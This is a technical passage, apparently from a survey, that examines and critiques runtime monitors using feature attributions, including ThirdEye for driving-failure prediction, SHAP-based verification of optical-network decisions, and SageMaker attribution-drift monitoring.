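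At 5 milliseconds a run, 120 runs one after another take at least 0.6 seconds, or six frames of a car's camera. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, which shortens the wait but uses capacity the car may need for other tasks. For a hospital scan or a scanned document, a delay of a second or even a minute is acceptable. The workshop paper's check takes less computation because it needs only one masked copy after the attributions. Leave-one-out attributions take far more computation because blanking each pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph separately requires 50,176 runs.

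Bhusal and colleagues measured the time per image on an older graphics card. Computing the spread of attributions took 54 milliseconds, PASA took 16 and MagNet took 0.7, although MagNet first needs about 21 minutes of training. PASA would finish between two frames of the car's camera if the car's network and images were similar in size to those tested.

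## ThirdEye: predicting driving failures from attribution maps

ThirdEye monitors a neural network that steers a simulated car, and raises an alarm when the network's attribution maps stop looking like those from normal driving. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system predicted up to 98% of failures, as much as three seconds before the car left the road. It monitors a stream of camera frames, whereas attribution-based confidence checks whether a single decision stays the same when parts of the input are masked.

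### An angle instead of a class

The steering network is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which learned to steer by imitating a human driver. It takes a camera image and outputs one number, a steering angle between −25° (full left) and +25° (full right). Because it isn't a classifier, it has no class probabilities, so a monitor can't use the largest output probability or the entropy.

It is also hard to tell whether a single output is wrong. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new scene, or how large a deviation should count as an error. They define failure by what the car does, such as leaving the road or crashing.

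The same monitoring idea works for a model that outputs a steering angle, because gradient methods can explain an angle as well as a class score. Testers can still compute recall and precision by checking whether the car left the road soon after an alarm.

Earlier work had given some evidence that attribution maps help predict driving failures. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a steering network's error. For steering angles below 30°, it detected 42% of errors above five degrees when given attribution maps and 18% when given camera images. For angles between 60° and 90°, it detected 68% with either input. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and the second network, unlike ThirdEye, had to learn from examples of errors.

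### SmoothGrad

ThirdEye starts from the gradient of the steering angle $f(x)$ with respect to each pixel. A network's output can have tiny ripples that make the gradient jump between nearly identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) therefore averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

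In the one-pixel function $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$, the sine term hardly affects the output, but it makes the gradient, $1 + \cos(1000x)$, swing between 0 and 2. Averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the input, with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.2, usually gives a value within about 0.3 of the underlying slope of 1.

ThirdEye uses 20 copies and a noise level of 20%, so each map takes 20 forward and backward passes. Stocco and colleagues call these "attention maps", but they are attributions, unrelated to the attention weights in a language model.

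### Three scores for each map

ThirdEye reduces each map to one number in one of three ways. For a map $h_t$ at frame $t$, with $N$ values in total, the scores are:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j h_{t,j}, \qquad \text{change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j}), \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (h_{t,j} - h'_{t,j})^2$$

In the third score, $h'_t$ is the map as rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then restore it. ThirdEye's autoencoder compresses each map to two numbers. Because it trains only on maps from normal driving, it should restore those well and unfamiliar ones badly.

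The other two scores are less straightforward. The researchers expected a failing network's attributions to be weaker and more scattered, which would lower the average, but the alarm goes off when the score is above the threshold. This may be because the software rescales each map to the same maximum, which would give a scattered map a higher average, but the paper doesn't mention rescaling.

As printed, the change score is the difference between two averages. If the bright region moved from the lane markings to the trees without changing its total intensity, the score would be zero. The score could also be negative, although the next step assumes positive scores. The software probably takes absolute values, and if it does so pixel by pixel, the same move would produce a score above zero.

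### A threshold from normal driving

Failures are too varied to collect in advance, so ThirdEye sets its threshold from normal driving alone:

1. Compute the scores for drives in sunny weather.
2. Divide them into windows of about a second and keep the highest score (or the mean) in each.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers with a shape $\kappa$ and a scale $\theta$.
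4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and find the threshold $\gamma$ that the fitted scores exceed with that probability:

$$\int_0^{\gamma} \frac{s^{\kappa-1}e^{-s/\theta}}{\Gamma(\kappa)\,\theta^{\kappa}}\,ds = 1-\alpha$$

Stocco and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5%. With one-second windows, that allows three false alarms a minute, which no driver would tolerate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow one in just under three hours, but the threshold would then depend on the far end of the fitted curve, where few normal windows are available to check the fit. The curve may not fit at all. In *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) found that the scores of some driving monitors didn't follow any standard distribution, and instead set their thresholds 10% above the highest score in normal driving.

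### The 2022 results

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator, with the car travelling at 30 miles per hour. They recorded 71 one-lap drives containing 349 failures. In 51 drives, a correctly trained network drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were absent from its training data. In the other 20, the weather was sunny, but the networks were faulty because a tool had damaged their training, for example by mislabelling some of the data or choosing a poor learning rate. These faulty networks caused 66% of the failures.

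The rival monitor was SelfOracle, from the 2019 paper. It uses an autoencoder to reconstruct the camera images and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. In its original test, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

The table averages the results over the three groups of drives (severe weather, milder weather and faulty networks) and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. The false-alarm column is calculated from the precision. F3 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $10PR/(9P+R)$, which gives recall much more weight than precision.

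| Score | Precision | Recall | False alarms per true alarm | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average | 55% | 89% | 0.8 | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change | 44% | 99% | 1.3 | 85 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 44% | 96% | 1.3 | 85 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 2.2 | 57 |

All these figures use the highest score in each window. With the mean, ThirdEye's recall falls to between 50% and 67%. The researchers chose the maximum because it did better on these same failures, which probably inflates the results a little.

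SelfOracle's F3 for severe weather also seems to be wrong. The paper reports 33, but its precision of 23% and recall of 87% give about 68. Using that value raises SelfOracle's average F3 to about 69 and cuts ThirdEye's advantage from 49% to roughly 25%.

The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, so readers can't check whether the 5% target held. It is also unclear where the false alarms occurred, because the researchers write in the methods section that they counted them in normal drives, but in the results section that they measured precision in anomalous conditions.

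### Faults that the camera doesn't show

ThirdEye's advantage in recall was largest for faulty networks, and it grew with the length of the warning:

| Cause of failure | Monitor | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | ThirdEye, change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe weather | SelfOracle | 90% | 92% | 77% |
| Milder weather | ThirdEye, change | 99% | 96% | 94% |
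| Milder weather | SelfOracle | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Faulty network | ThirdEye, change | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Faulty network | SelfOracle | 97% | 70% | 54% |

SelfOracle's score depends only on the image, so a sound network and a faulty one get the same score for the same view of a sunny road. The view becomes unusual only once the car has begun to go wrong, which is why SelfOracle predicts failures well one second ahead but badly three seconds ahead. ThirdEye's maps come from the network's own gradients, so they can change while the view is still ordinary. In one example from the paper, a faulty network misses a right-hand bend and drives straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spikes a few seconds before the car leaves the road, but SelfOracle's crosses the threshold only afterwards.

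ThirdEye may have near-perfect recall on faulty networks because it raises an alarm almost constantly when they are driving. The researchers set the threshold using the sound network, and a faulty network may produce different maps all the time, even when it is driving well. A constant alarm would catch every failure regardless of the lead time, which fits ThirdEye's steady recall of 99% or 100%. The example is evidence against this explanation, but for only one drive. Detecting a faulty network is useful, but engineers could do that once, before the car goes on the road. To show that ThirdEye predicts when a failure will happen, the researchers would have to report how often it raises an alarm while a faulty network is driving safely.

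### The same group's second test

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), co-written by two of ThirdEye's developers, compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two measures of the steering network's uncertainty. The first is the variance of the steering angles from a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, gets a similar spread from one network by switching off random parts of it on repeated runs.

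They also corrected a flaw in the earlier test, which had treated every 15 frames as one second although the recordings had different frame rates. Each monitor used the threshold that suited it best. For 265 failures, the averages were:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3, all | F3, severe weather | F3, milder weather | F3, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change | 24% | 88% | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |
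| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

ThirdEye's overall advantage over SelfOracle did not hold. ThirdEye still did better than SelfOracle on faulty networks, but it raised about three false alarms for every true one, and both ensembles beat it in every group of drives. It was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. The five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, so if the 105-times figure refers to that ensemble, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image.

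Grewal and colleagues included only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake in their ensembles. The ensembles' results on faulty networks therefore seem to be based on the images recorded during the faulty drives, not on the faulty networks' own uncertainty. If so, those images contained warning signs that SelfOracle missed.

Ayerdi and colleagues got a very different result when they tested ensembles built from faulty networks on ThirdEye's simulator recordings. At their stricter threshold, the ensembles caught only 22% of the failures that faulty networks caused. SelfOracle caught 79% but raised false alarms on 17% of the normal drives. They accepted an alarm at any time between one departure from the road and the next, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for a one-second window. But the size of the difference suggests that thresholds and time windows affect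 these comparisons about as much as the choice of monitor.

### A small rover and larger driving systems

Ayerdi and colleagues also ran monitors on a physical vehicle, a small rover that drives at up to 0.4 metres a second along a road marked with coloured tape. Their own monitor checks that the steering angle changes sign when the camera image is mirrored, and raises an alarm if the angle departs far from this rule. The check takes only one extra run of the network per frame.

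The mirror check caught every failure by a faulty network on both test tracks. It raised false alarms on none of the normal laps on one track and 10% on the other. SelfOracle caught at most 12% of the failures, and an ensemble caught 53% and 33% on the two tracks respectively. Ayerdi and colleagues did not run ThirdEye, which they say needs too much computation for small onboard computers.

They did test whether the monitors raise constant alarms. When mildly faulty networks completed the lap safely, the mirror check raised an alarm on 53% of laps on one track and 23% on the other, and the ensemble did so on 43% and 13%. Monitors that respond to a network's internal faults may therefore often raise alarms when no failure is coming. ThirdEye has not been tested this way.

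More recent work has moved from steering networks to complete driving systems. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator and tried to predict collisions within three seconds. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, SelfOracle recognised 31% of the dangerous frames on a highway and 53% at a junction. A monitor that reads the messages between Apollo's modules, such as detected obstacles and planned paths, recognised 47% and 76%. The paper mentions monitoring with attribution maps but doesn't test it.

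Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a monitor needs to use the planner's internal values. Using recordings of real roads, they tried to predict when a planned path would be off by more than two metres on average. A monitor that used the internal values had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal values did not clearly improve it.

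ThirdEye uses gradients, not internal values, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. But neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 one compared it with a monitor that uses only the steering angle, such as one that raises an alarm when the angle jumps about from frame to frame. That comparison would take almost no computation and would show whether the maps add anything.

### Does ThirdEye need faithful maps?

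ThirdEye can predict failures even if its maps highlight the wrong pixels, as long as the maps look different before a failure. In a snowstorm, even an edge detector, which ignores the network, would produce unusual maps. But if the road is sunny and the network is faulty, the maps can reveal the fault only if they depend on the network's weights. Plain gradient maps changed when researchers scrambled the weights of image classifiers, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so its maps probably depend on the weights too. They could still be wrong about which pixels determined the steering angle.

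The noise that SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixels outside the range of real images. A black pixel, for example, becomes darker than black in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values cause part of the noise that remains in the maps. This flaw matters much less to ThirdEye than to a person reading a map, because the maps from normal driving have it too.

ThirdEye's results also suggest that it hardly uses the maps as explanations. The paper motivates the method with a picture in which the highlighted area spreads from the lanes to the background before a failure, but the average score does not depend on where the bright pixels are. It still reached an F3 of 83, compared with 85 for the autoencoder, which can take their position into account.

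If the software doesn't rescale the maps, the average mostly measures how strongly the steering angle reacts to small changes in the image. An engineer can measure this more directly, without computing any attributions, by adding noise to the image and seeing how far the angle moves. For small random noise of size $\sigma$, the angle varies with a standard deviation of about $\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert$, where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the length of the gradient. One of Ayerdi and colleagues' checks does this with a single noisy copy of the image. On ThirdEye's simulator recordings, it caught 64% of the failures by faulty networks and 34% of those in bad weather, with no false alarms in normal driving.

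One could test directly whether ThirdEye needs faithful maps by replacing SmoothGrad with an edge detector, or with maps from an untrained network, and measuring how much recall it loses. Stocco and colleagues tried only SmoothGrad. Faithfulness would matter more if an engineer used the map after an alarm to find out what went wrong, for example whether the network followed a shadow instead of the lane.

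## Checking explanations against physics in an optical network

Explanation-based runtime verification accepts an uncertain decision only if its attributions support the decision and agree with known physics. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for fibre networks that act on a classifier's decisions automatically. ThirdEye relies only on attribution maps looking different before a failure. This method uses rules about which features have the largest attributions and in which direction they push the decision, so an engineer can read the rules and dispute them.

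### Deciding whether a light path will work

A light path is a route through a fibre network that carries a signal as light. Before setting one up, the operator estimates its quality of transmission, meaning whether enough of the bits will arrive correctly. Noise builds up along the route because each stretch of fibre (a span) ends in an amplifier that adds some. A high-order modulation format such as 64-QAM packs more bits into each symbol than a low-order one such as BPSK, but noise corrupts it more easily.

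The classifier is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It outputs a probability $p$ that the path is feasible and approves the path if $p$ reaches a threshold. Ayoub and colleagues treat false approvals, which give a customer a bad connection, as more serious than false refusals, which waste capacity.

The data come from Fraunhofer HHI's *QoT Dataset Collection*, which contains four datasets of more than 1.2 million simulated light paths each. The simulator calculates each path's bit error rate from a formula for noise, and the label records whether that rate is acceptable. Ayoub and colleagues drew 30,000 paths from each of two datasets and averaged their results over five random splits, each with 9,000 paths for testing.

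### The two checks

The verifier works in four steps:

1. Rank the decisions by entropy and flag the most uncertain ones, between 0.5% and 5% of the total. All other decisions take effect unchecked.
2. Compute SHAP values for each flagged decision. A positive value $\phi_j$ means that feature $j$ pushes towards "feasible".
3. Find the set $T_K$ of the $K$ features with the largest absolute values. The experiments used $K = 4$.
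4. Accept the decision if it passes both checks below. Otherwise defer it to an operator or a cautious fallback.

The coherence check adds up the strongest attributions:

$$W(x) = \sum_{j \in T_K(x)} \phi_j(x)$$

An approval passes if $W > 0$, and a refusal passes if $W < 0$. Ayoub and colleagues reason that a decision may depend on weak secondary effects or a fragile interaction if the strongest features count against it.

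The physics check uses a set $P$ of three features that affect the signal: path length, number of spans and modulation order. At least one of them must be among the four strongest features. In addition, a high value of any of them must not count in favour of feasibility:

$$T_K \cap P \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_j \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j \in T_K \cap P \text{ with } x_j > t_j$$

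The limit $t_j$ is the 80th percentile of the feature in the training data, so a path counts as long if it is longer than 80% of the training paths.

Here are two imaginary flagged paths, in a network where the classifier's average output is 0.9:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Modulation order | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Number of spans | −0.10 | +0.10 |
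| Path length | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Fourth feature | +0.05 (frequency) | −0.05 (link occupation) |
| $W$ | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| Verdict | Accept | Defer |

Path A uses 64-QAM, and the negative attribution for this high modulation order agrees with physics. The strongest features also support the refusal, so both checks pass. Path B is fairly short, so it is physically reasonable that its length and spans count in its favour. But the modulation order outweighs them, so $W$ is negative and the verifier defers the approval.

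Houssiany, Ayoub and colleagues used an earlier form of this idea in *Using SHAP Values to Validate Model's Uncertain Decision* (2023). They identified uncertain light-path decisions with quantile regression, which predicts a range instead of a single value, and reported that SHAP values could validate up to 90% of those decisions.

### The published results

Ayoub and colleagues compared the verifier with entropy rejection, which defers every flagged decision. The table shows how many of all decisions each method deferred, and how far the false-positive rate (the share of infeasible paths that the system approves) fell among the decisions that remained:

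| Dataset | Flagged | Deferred, entropy | Deferred, verifier | Fall in false-positive rate, entropy | Fall in false-positive rate, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.51% | 0.20% | 44.3% | 46.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.33% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.06% | 0.55% | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.54% | 0.26% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.06% | 0.52% | 36.7% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.04% | 0.78% | 45.1% | 46.7% |
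| 2 | 5% | 5.06% | 1.81% | 78.9% | 80.9% |

(The table omits dataset 1 with 5% flagged, because the published entropy figures for it contradict each other.)

The verifier seems to defer less often than uncertainty alone and to reduce the false-positive rate more. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that it filters more selectively, though they call the work a proof of concept.

The larger fall can't mean that the verifier caught more false approvals. It only defers cases that entropy has already flagged, and entropy rejection defers all of those. The difference comes from the denominator of the rate:

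$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{false approvals}}{\text{false approvals} + \text{correct refusals}}$$

Entropy rejection also defers many correct refusals, which shrinks the denominator and raises the rate. The verifier leaves nearly all of them in place.

### Which decisions the verifier deferred

The paper gives only percentage changes, but a reader who knows how many paths were feasible can estimate the counts behind them. It doesn't name its two datasets. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Troia and colleagues, 2023) used one dataset based on a US network and another based on Telefónica's Spanish network. Fraunhofer HHI lists 93.68% of the paths in the first as feasible and 71.87% in the second, and the 2026 paper's percentages fit these figures well.

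On that assumption, a test set from dataset 1 has about 569 infeasible paths, and the classifier wrongly approves about 20 of them. The following counts, for 2% flagged, are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper:

| Flagged decision | Deferred by entropy rejection | Deferred by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False approval | 17 | 17 |
| Correct approval | 31 | 31 |
| False refusal | 19 | 0 |
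| Correct refusal | 118 | 2 |
| Total | 185 | 50 |

The false-negative rate, the share of feasible paths that the system refuses, is the clearest evidence for the verifier's column. It fell by 97% under entropy rejection but rose by 0.37% under the verifier. The rise would be about this small if the verifier deferred no false refusals and removed about 31 correct approvals from the total. These counts could be off by a few cases because the paper averages percentages over five splits.

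The verifier therefore seems to have deferred practically every flagged approval and accepted practically every flagged refusal. The same calculation for dataset 2 with 5% flagged gives about 160 flagged approvals, and the verifier deferred about 163 cases. Deferring every uncertain approval would have produced nearly the same results without computing any SHAP values, but Ayoub and colleagues did not test that rule.

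Their figures do allow a comparison at similar deferral rates, if one sets the verifier beside entropy rejection with a smaller flagged share:

| Dataset | Method | Deferred | Fall in false-positive rate | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entropy, 0.5% flagged | 0.51% | 44.3% | 0.23% |
| 1 | Verifier, 2% flagged | 0.55% | 83.5% | 0.19% |
| 2 | Entropy, 2% flagged | 2.04% | 45.1% | 0.68% |
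| 2 | Verifier, 5% flagged | 1.81% | 80.9% | 0.36% |

For the same amount of work, the verifier prevents nearly twice as many false approvals as entropy rejection. Entropy rejection prevents more errors overall, because it also catches false refusals. An operator who cares mainly about false approvals is better off with the verifier than with plain entropy rejection, but reviewing only the uncertain approvals would probably work just as well.

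More training data might help more than either method. In a 2023 study, Ayoub and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on about a million paths per dataset and reached 99.8% accuracy on the US network and 99.7% on the Spanish network. The 2026 classifiers were trained on 21,000 paths each, and their reconstructed accuracies are about 99.6% and 99.0%. If the datasets are the same, the larger training sets removed over half of the errors without deferring anything.

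### Why uncertain approvals fail the coherence check

The likely reason is that SHAP uses the average output as its reference point. By completeness, a decision's SHAP values add up to its output minus that average. The average is high when most paths are feasible, and the 2023 study reports 0.9 for the US network. An uncertain decision has an output near 0.5, so its SHAP values add up to about −0.4, whether the output is just above or just below the approval threshold. The four strongest features usually account for most of that total, so $W$ is usually negative too, which contradicts an approval and supports a refusal.

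This happened to both imaginary paths above. Their outputs differ by only 0.14, and the modulation order counts heavily against both, but one passes and the other fails because the decisions differ.

SHAP software for XGBoost often explains the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability, and the paper does not specify which it used. The argument holds either way, because the log-odds of an uncertain case are near zero, while the average across all paths is well above zero if the classifier confidently approves most of them.

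If the check added up all the features instead of four, it would defer exactly the flagged approvals whose output is below average. With an average of 0.9, that is the same as raising the approval threshold for flagged cases to 0.9, which an operator can do without explanations.

The argument depends on the class balance. Feasible light paths make up 71.87% to 93.68% of each dataset in Fraunhofer HHI's collection. Fraunhofer HHI notes that light paths in working networks rarely fail their quality requirements, so the same imbalance is likely in practice. In an application where most cases are negative, such as screening for a rare disease, the average would be low. The check would then accept uncertain positive decisions and defer uncertain negative ones, the reverse of what it does here, and an engineer who copied the method might not notice.

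The check would come closer to its stated purpose if the attributions measured the distance from the approval threshold instead of the average, for example by using borderline paths as the reference. The sum of all the attributions would then always support the decision. The sum of the top four would contradict it only when many weaker features had outweighed them, which is the situation Ayoub and colleagues wanted to detect. Nobody has yet shown that such decisions are wrong more often than other uncertain ones.

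The coherence check can also pass a false approval. The 2023 study shows a US path with 8-QAM modulation that the classifier wrongly approved. The path's modulation order counted against it, and its length and number of spans counted equally strongly in its favour. A neighbouring light path tipped the decision because it used a low-order format, which the classifier associated with good quality. The contributions of the four strongest features add up to a positive number, so the approval passes the check. The classifier's output for this path was also above the average of 0.9, so the entropy filter would probably not have flagged it in the first place.

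### Physics as a partial specification

The physics check is closer to classical runtime verification, because engineers can state it in terms a monitor can evaluate. The rule "a long path must not count in favour of feasibility" refers only to a length, a limit and the sign of an attribution, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. The rule is a partial specification, so a decision can satisfy it and still be wrong, for instance because the noise comes from neighbouring channels.

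Optical engineers know that noise grows with distance and that high-order formats tolerate less of it, but someone still has to choose the rule's features, the number $K$ and the 80th percentile. Ayoub and colleagues confirmed the expected directions against the model's own SHAP values over the whole dataset, and applied the rule only to features with a consistent trend. This makes the check partly circular, because if the model had learned a wrong trend for some feature, the inspection could lead engineers to leave that feature out of the rule, and the monitor would never report the mistake.

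The requirement that one of the three physical features be among the top four probably has little effect. In the 2023 study, modulation order and number of spans had far larger SHAP values than any other feature on both datasets, so nearly every decision would meet the requirement. The 2026 paper doesn't report how many cases each check deferred. The coherence check alone could account for almost all the deferrals, so the results don't show whether the physics check contributed anything.

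A correct decision can break the rule when features interact. Network planners give long routes low-order formats, which tolerate the noise. In the US data, every path with one of the two lowest-order formats, BPSK and QPSK, is feasible, and some of these paths have more than 100 spans. No infeasible path has more than 76. The classifier learned this pattern. In the 2023 study, a low-order format counted more strongly towards "feasible" when the path had many spans than when it had few. If a path with 100 spans gets a positive attribution for its spans, the decision to approve it fails the physics check even though it is correct. The classifier would usually be confident about such a path, so the entropy filter would seldom pass it to the verifier. But an engineer who applied the check to every decision could get many false alarms.

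The opposite problem, a violation that the attributions don't reveal, appears in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026). The models predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and one physical specification covers sites where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. In one prediction that violated this specification, groundwater depth had the smallest SHAP value of the four features, −0.12, so a check of the top three would have missed it. Checking all four would not have revealed the violation either, because groundwater depth had the correct sign. It counted against sliding, but not strongly enough to change the prediction.

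That paper instead states its rules in terms of inputs and outputs, and uses a program to prove that the model obeys them or to find a counterexample. An optical engineer could similarly require that lengthening a path, with everything else fixed, never turns a refusal into an approval. A monitor could test this by rerunning the classifier with a longer path. The test needs no attributions, and a long route with a suitable format would not trigger it, because the test changes only the length of a given path.

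### Verifiers for network attacks and radio networks

A monitor can also learn what normal explanations look like, so engineers don't have to write rules. Barnard, Marchetti and DaSilva (2022), in *Robust Network Intrusion Detection through Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, did this for a classifier that labels network traffic as normal or malicious. They computed 41 SHAP values for each training example and trained an autoencoder to compress them to 14 numbers, much as ThirdEye does with attribution maps. The monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors in training.

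The test data contained 17 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data:

| | Recall | Precision | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 65.6% | 96.8% | Any attack |
| Explanation monitor alone | 89.4% | 43.0% | New attacks only |
| Alarm from either | 97.8% | 91.1% | Any attack |

The monitor raised recall substantially with little loss of precision, so it clearly found attacks that the classifier missed. It is less clear that the explanations were responsible, because Barnard and colleagues did not train the same autoencoder on the raw traffic features, which would have isolated the explanations' effect. They did show that normal and malicious traffic overlap in a plot of the raw training data and separate in a plot of its SHAP values. But some separation was to be expected, because SHAP values add up to the classifier's output minus a constant, and the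 classifier had learned to separate those same examples.

Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, avoided attributions. Their system monitors an AI agent that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among three services, or "slices": fast broadband, connected machines and low-delay traffic. The agent decides every 250 milliseconds, and they considered SHAP too slow for this. They trained a separate set of decision trees to predict a user's slice from the same measurements the agent receives, such as the data rate. The operator already knows the true slice, so a wrong prediction is a sign that the user's traffic has drifted or that the agent's behaviour no longer fits its training.

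The trees guessed correctly 82% of the time for one agent and 91% for another. If every wrong guess raised an alarm, 18% of ordinary cases would trigger one for the first agent and 9% for the second. The experiment measured only how well the trees recognise slices. It did not test whether an agent makes worse decisions when the trees guess wrong. Soundrarajan and colleagues say that the method checks consistency and gives no formal guarantee.

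### Letting another signal raise the alarm

The roles can also be reversed, so that a separate error detector raises the alarm and an explanation helps a person review it. SafetyCage, a framework that Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, presented in 2025, works this way. The detector can be as simple as a threshold on the largest output probability. For each flagged decision, SafetyCage offers the reviewer one of three kinds of evidence:

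- Similar past mistakes. For a handwritten 9 that a network had read as a 5, the reviewer sees the most similar earlier images that the network had wrongly labelled 5.
- Unusual features. For a patient whose heart-disease prediction was wrong, an outlier detector pointed to an extreme age.
- Harmless changes. A language model rewrote a negative film review ten times, and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative for seven of the rewrites.

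Johnsen and colleagues call these "explorations" rather than explanations because they suggest a cause without establishing it. The patient's age was unusual, but the classifier might have made the same mistake with a younger patient.

The detectors did better than guessing but were far from reliable. Johnsen and colleagues reported Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect detector and 0 is guessing. In the heart-disease test, the classifier was right 85% of the time and the detector raised 30 alarms, about 13% of the cases. The detector's judgement was correct in 87% of cases, compared with 85% for a detector that never raised an alarm. These figures imply that roughly 17 of the 30 alarms were correct and that the detector missed about half of the classifier's errors.

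Attributions can also explain why a runtime check raised an alarm. In *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, Bonnier (2025) trained an error detector, a model that predicts when a classifier will be wrong, using the classifier's internal values and its mistakes on validation data. Bonnier then applied Shapley values to the predicted probability of an error instead of the classifier's score, so a reviewer can see which words or table entries made a mistake seem likely. The error detector beat all nine other methods in seven of 12 tests, though by less than 0.03 each time. The tests used data that combined text and tables, and classifiers based on the language model BERT.

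Bonnier checks these explanations against those from other methods, which can share the same faults. Neither Bonnier nor Johnsen and colleagues tested whether the extra information helps reviewers make better decisions. It might not, given that heat maps hardly helped clinicians resist a biased model in the hospital study in *JAMA*.

In *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026), a network engineer who isn't an AI specialist reviews light-path decisions that look unusual, and a language model puts the SHAP values into words. People rated 40 of these explanations for correctness, scope and usefulness. A more direct test of whether the explanations help would give engineers a mix of right and wrong approvals and count how many of the wrong ones they reject with and without the explanation.

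## Tracking attributions over time in deployed models

Attribution drift is a change over time in how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. To detect it, a monitor compares the attributions of many recent decisions with those from the training data. The monitor can warn an operator that an input is faulty or that the model is being applied to a different population. It can't stop a single bad decision, which the verifier for optical networks is meant to do.

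### Why operators don't wait for labels

Comparing predictions with true labels is the most direct way to notice that a model is failing, but labels often come late. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, mention delays of days, weeks or months in fraud detection, credit lending and online advertising. Until the labels arrive, a model with a broken input can keep producing wrong predictions without anyone noticing. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, give the example of an engineer who switches a data field from feet to inches, which causes no crash.

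Until labels arrive, an operator can look for changes in the model's inputs, outputs or attributions. An input monitor raises an alarm for any feature whose values have shifted, even if the model hardly uses it. An output monitor can miss changes that cancel out, and it doesn't show which feature caused a change. Monitoring attributions might avoid these problems because they measure each feature's effect on the prediction.

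### Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor

Model Monitor is a service for models that run on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Amazon launched it in December 2019 to detect changes in data, and added attribution drift a year later. The attribution monitor works in four steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for the training data and combine them into one importance score per feature.
2. Do the same for a batch of live decisions, such as those of the past hour.
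3. Rank the features by importance in each set.
4. Compare the two rankings, and raise an alert if their agreement falls below 0.90.

The measure of agreement is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from the evaluation of search engines. Let $f_i$ be the feature in position $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ the feature in position $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ the importance of feature $f$ in the training data. With $m$ features,

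$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The logarithm gives less weight to lower positions, so the score falls most when a feature that was important in training drops far down the live ranking.

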